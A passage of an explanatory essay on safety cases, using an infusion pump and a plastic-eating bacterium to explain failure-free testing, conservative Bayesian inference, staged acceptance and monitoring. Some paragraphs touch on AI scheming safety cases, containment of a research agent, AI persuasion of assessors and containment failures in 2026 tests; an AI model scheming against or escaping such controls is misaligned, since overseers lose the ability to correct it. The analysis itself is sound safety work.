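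Assessors should be harder to sway than members of the public in a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, because they have more time and can consult colleagues and test the pump. People who knew more about the issue also changed their views less, but the difference was small. The AI advantage was 5.4 points among the better informed and 7.0 among the less informed. In a debate, an equally fast opponent might cancel much of the effect. A review that involves AI could also limit the length of answers and give assessors a few days to check each one. Better still, it could count an answer only after somebody has checked the evidence behind it.

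### Use without failure

Tests can reveal faults that nobody has thought of, because a faulty pump can fail in a trial whether or not the fault is in the hazard log. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of failure-free trials.

The trials have to resemble real use, the system has to stay the same, and the testers have to recognise failures. Even then, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of aircraft.

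*Conservative Bayesian inference* supports a stronger conclusion from the same trials by combining them with existing confidence. Suppose the maker's design work and analysis justify 90 per cent confidence that the pump has no deadly fault, but nobody knows how often a faulty pump would fail. The pump then passes 3,000 realistic trials.

If a faulty pump failed in one use in ten, the trials would almost certainly have exposed it. If it failed once in a billion uses, it would probably pass the trials, but the next use would be very unlikely to trigger the fault. The worst possibility lies between these, at a fault that appears about once in 3,000 uses. The method assumes this worst case, which is why it is called conservative. With *n* trials and a faulty pump that fails at rate *f*, the chance that the next use fails is

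(1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ)

With *p* at 0.9, *n* at 3,000 and *f* at 1 in 3,000, this comes to about 1 in 76,000. The same reasoning gives the highest chance of at least one failure over a longer period, with the worst value of *f* for each:

| Uses after the 3,000 trials | Highest chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 300 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 2.6% |
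| 1,000,000 | 9.8% |

Without earlier confidence from the maker's design work, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 uses would be about even, so that work matters a great deal in the near term. The trials hardly help over a million uses, because they would almost certainly have missed a fault that appears once in 170,000 uses. The hospital is left with nearly all of the original 10 per cent doubt.

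The weak point is the 90 per cent confidence that a pump has no deadly fault, because all the earlier doubts about incomplete hazard lists apply to it.

### Acceptance in stages

The table is a reason to accept a system for a short period first, then use its record in that period to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. When a type of aircraft enters service, a regulator needs assurance only about the first few aircraft in their first few months, not about the whole working life of every aircraft of that type. They say that around 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough to begin, and the hours flown supply the evidence for extending the acceptance.

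Releasing a product in stages can reveal faults while few people are exposed. Suppose a pump has a fault that kills one patient in 10,000 uses, and it takes a month to recognise a death and withdraw the pump. If hospitals use the pump 100,000 times in the first month, about ten patients die. If the regulator instead allows 2,000 uses in the first month, 20,000 in the second, and general use only after that, the expected number of deaths before withdrawal is about three. A first month without deaths would be weak evidence of safety, because a pump with this fault has an 82 per cent chance of causing none in 2,000 uses.

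If staff blame the patient's illness for half of these deaths, the expected number rises to about five. Whoever monitors the pump has to allow for cases that are never reported. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the mathematician Abraham Wald, who advised the American air force during the Second World War. Returning aircraft had fewer bullet holes in their engines than elsewhere, and Wald saw that this was because aircraft hit in the engine were less likely to return. Reports of pump faults likewise mostly concern patients who survived or whose deaths puzzled somebody.

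Hawkins builds this kind of follow-up into the safety case. For example, a claim that staff use the pump correctly rests partly on training records and audits that will not exist until hospitals have the pump. Hawkins adds that a monitor works only if people know what it should watch for, so hospitals also need a general way to report unexpected hazards. If a report contradicts the safety case, the operator may have to restrict the system or stop using it while engineers work out what the report means.

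Acceptance is provisional only if somebody has said in advance what would end it. For the pump, acceptance might end after any recorded dose above the limit, more than one overridden alarm per thousand uses, a software change, or two years. Once a hospital has bought 500 pumps, its managers will find reasons to treat a bad report as an exception, so the regulator should set the conditions before the sale and name the person who can stop their use.

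*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that AI developers state what behaviour would invalidate a safety case. DeepMind's argument relied on its model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to add because they make models more useful. Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases for AI to guide decisions throughout a system's life.

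### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Staged acceptance relies on small failures to prevent large ones. It therefore needs a *low-stakes* setting, which the sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines as one where the most that any single decision can lose, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next correction, is small compared with everything at stake. One use of the pump can kill one patient, and a few thousand uses may pass before anybody acts. That loss would be serious, but hospitals and their other patients would survive it. One release of the plastic-eating bacterium can ruin the whole sea, so faster correction doesn't help, because the first decision can already do too much damage.

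A release can't be kept small at first, because a bacterium released in one bay can spread to the next. Even if the bacterium stayed in one bay, success in the early months would not be very reassuring, because damage might appear only when the population is large. Any trial could also cause a disaster itself.

The team that studied understanding encountered a version of this problem in its example of a fictional robotics company. The safety argument included a claim about taking the AI's code out of use, and the team raised three challenges about timing. Staff need time to respond after they detect a problem, the AI may become more capable while the claim is still in force, and some of the AI's code will already be in robots that customers own.

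A developer can try to make such a setting low-stakes by containing the system. In the debate sketch, the copy of the agent that does research runs in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developers reset it perhaps every 12 hours. The bacterium's maker could also use sealed tanks. Containment is a sensible precaution, but "nothing can get out" is another safety claim that people may wrongly believe, as AI developers did in the security tests of 2026.

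Monitoring can still help if a lesser incident gives warning of the catastrophe, as the burst duct on another Nimrod did. Suppose 60 per cent of potential disasters are preceded by a lesser incident that somebody recognises as a warning, and people stop the system in time in half of those cases. Provisional acceptance would then prevent 30 per cent of the disasters. Preventing the rest would depend entirely on evidence gathered before the release.
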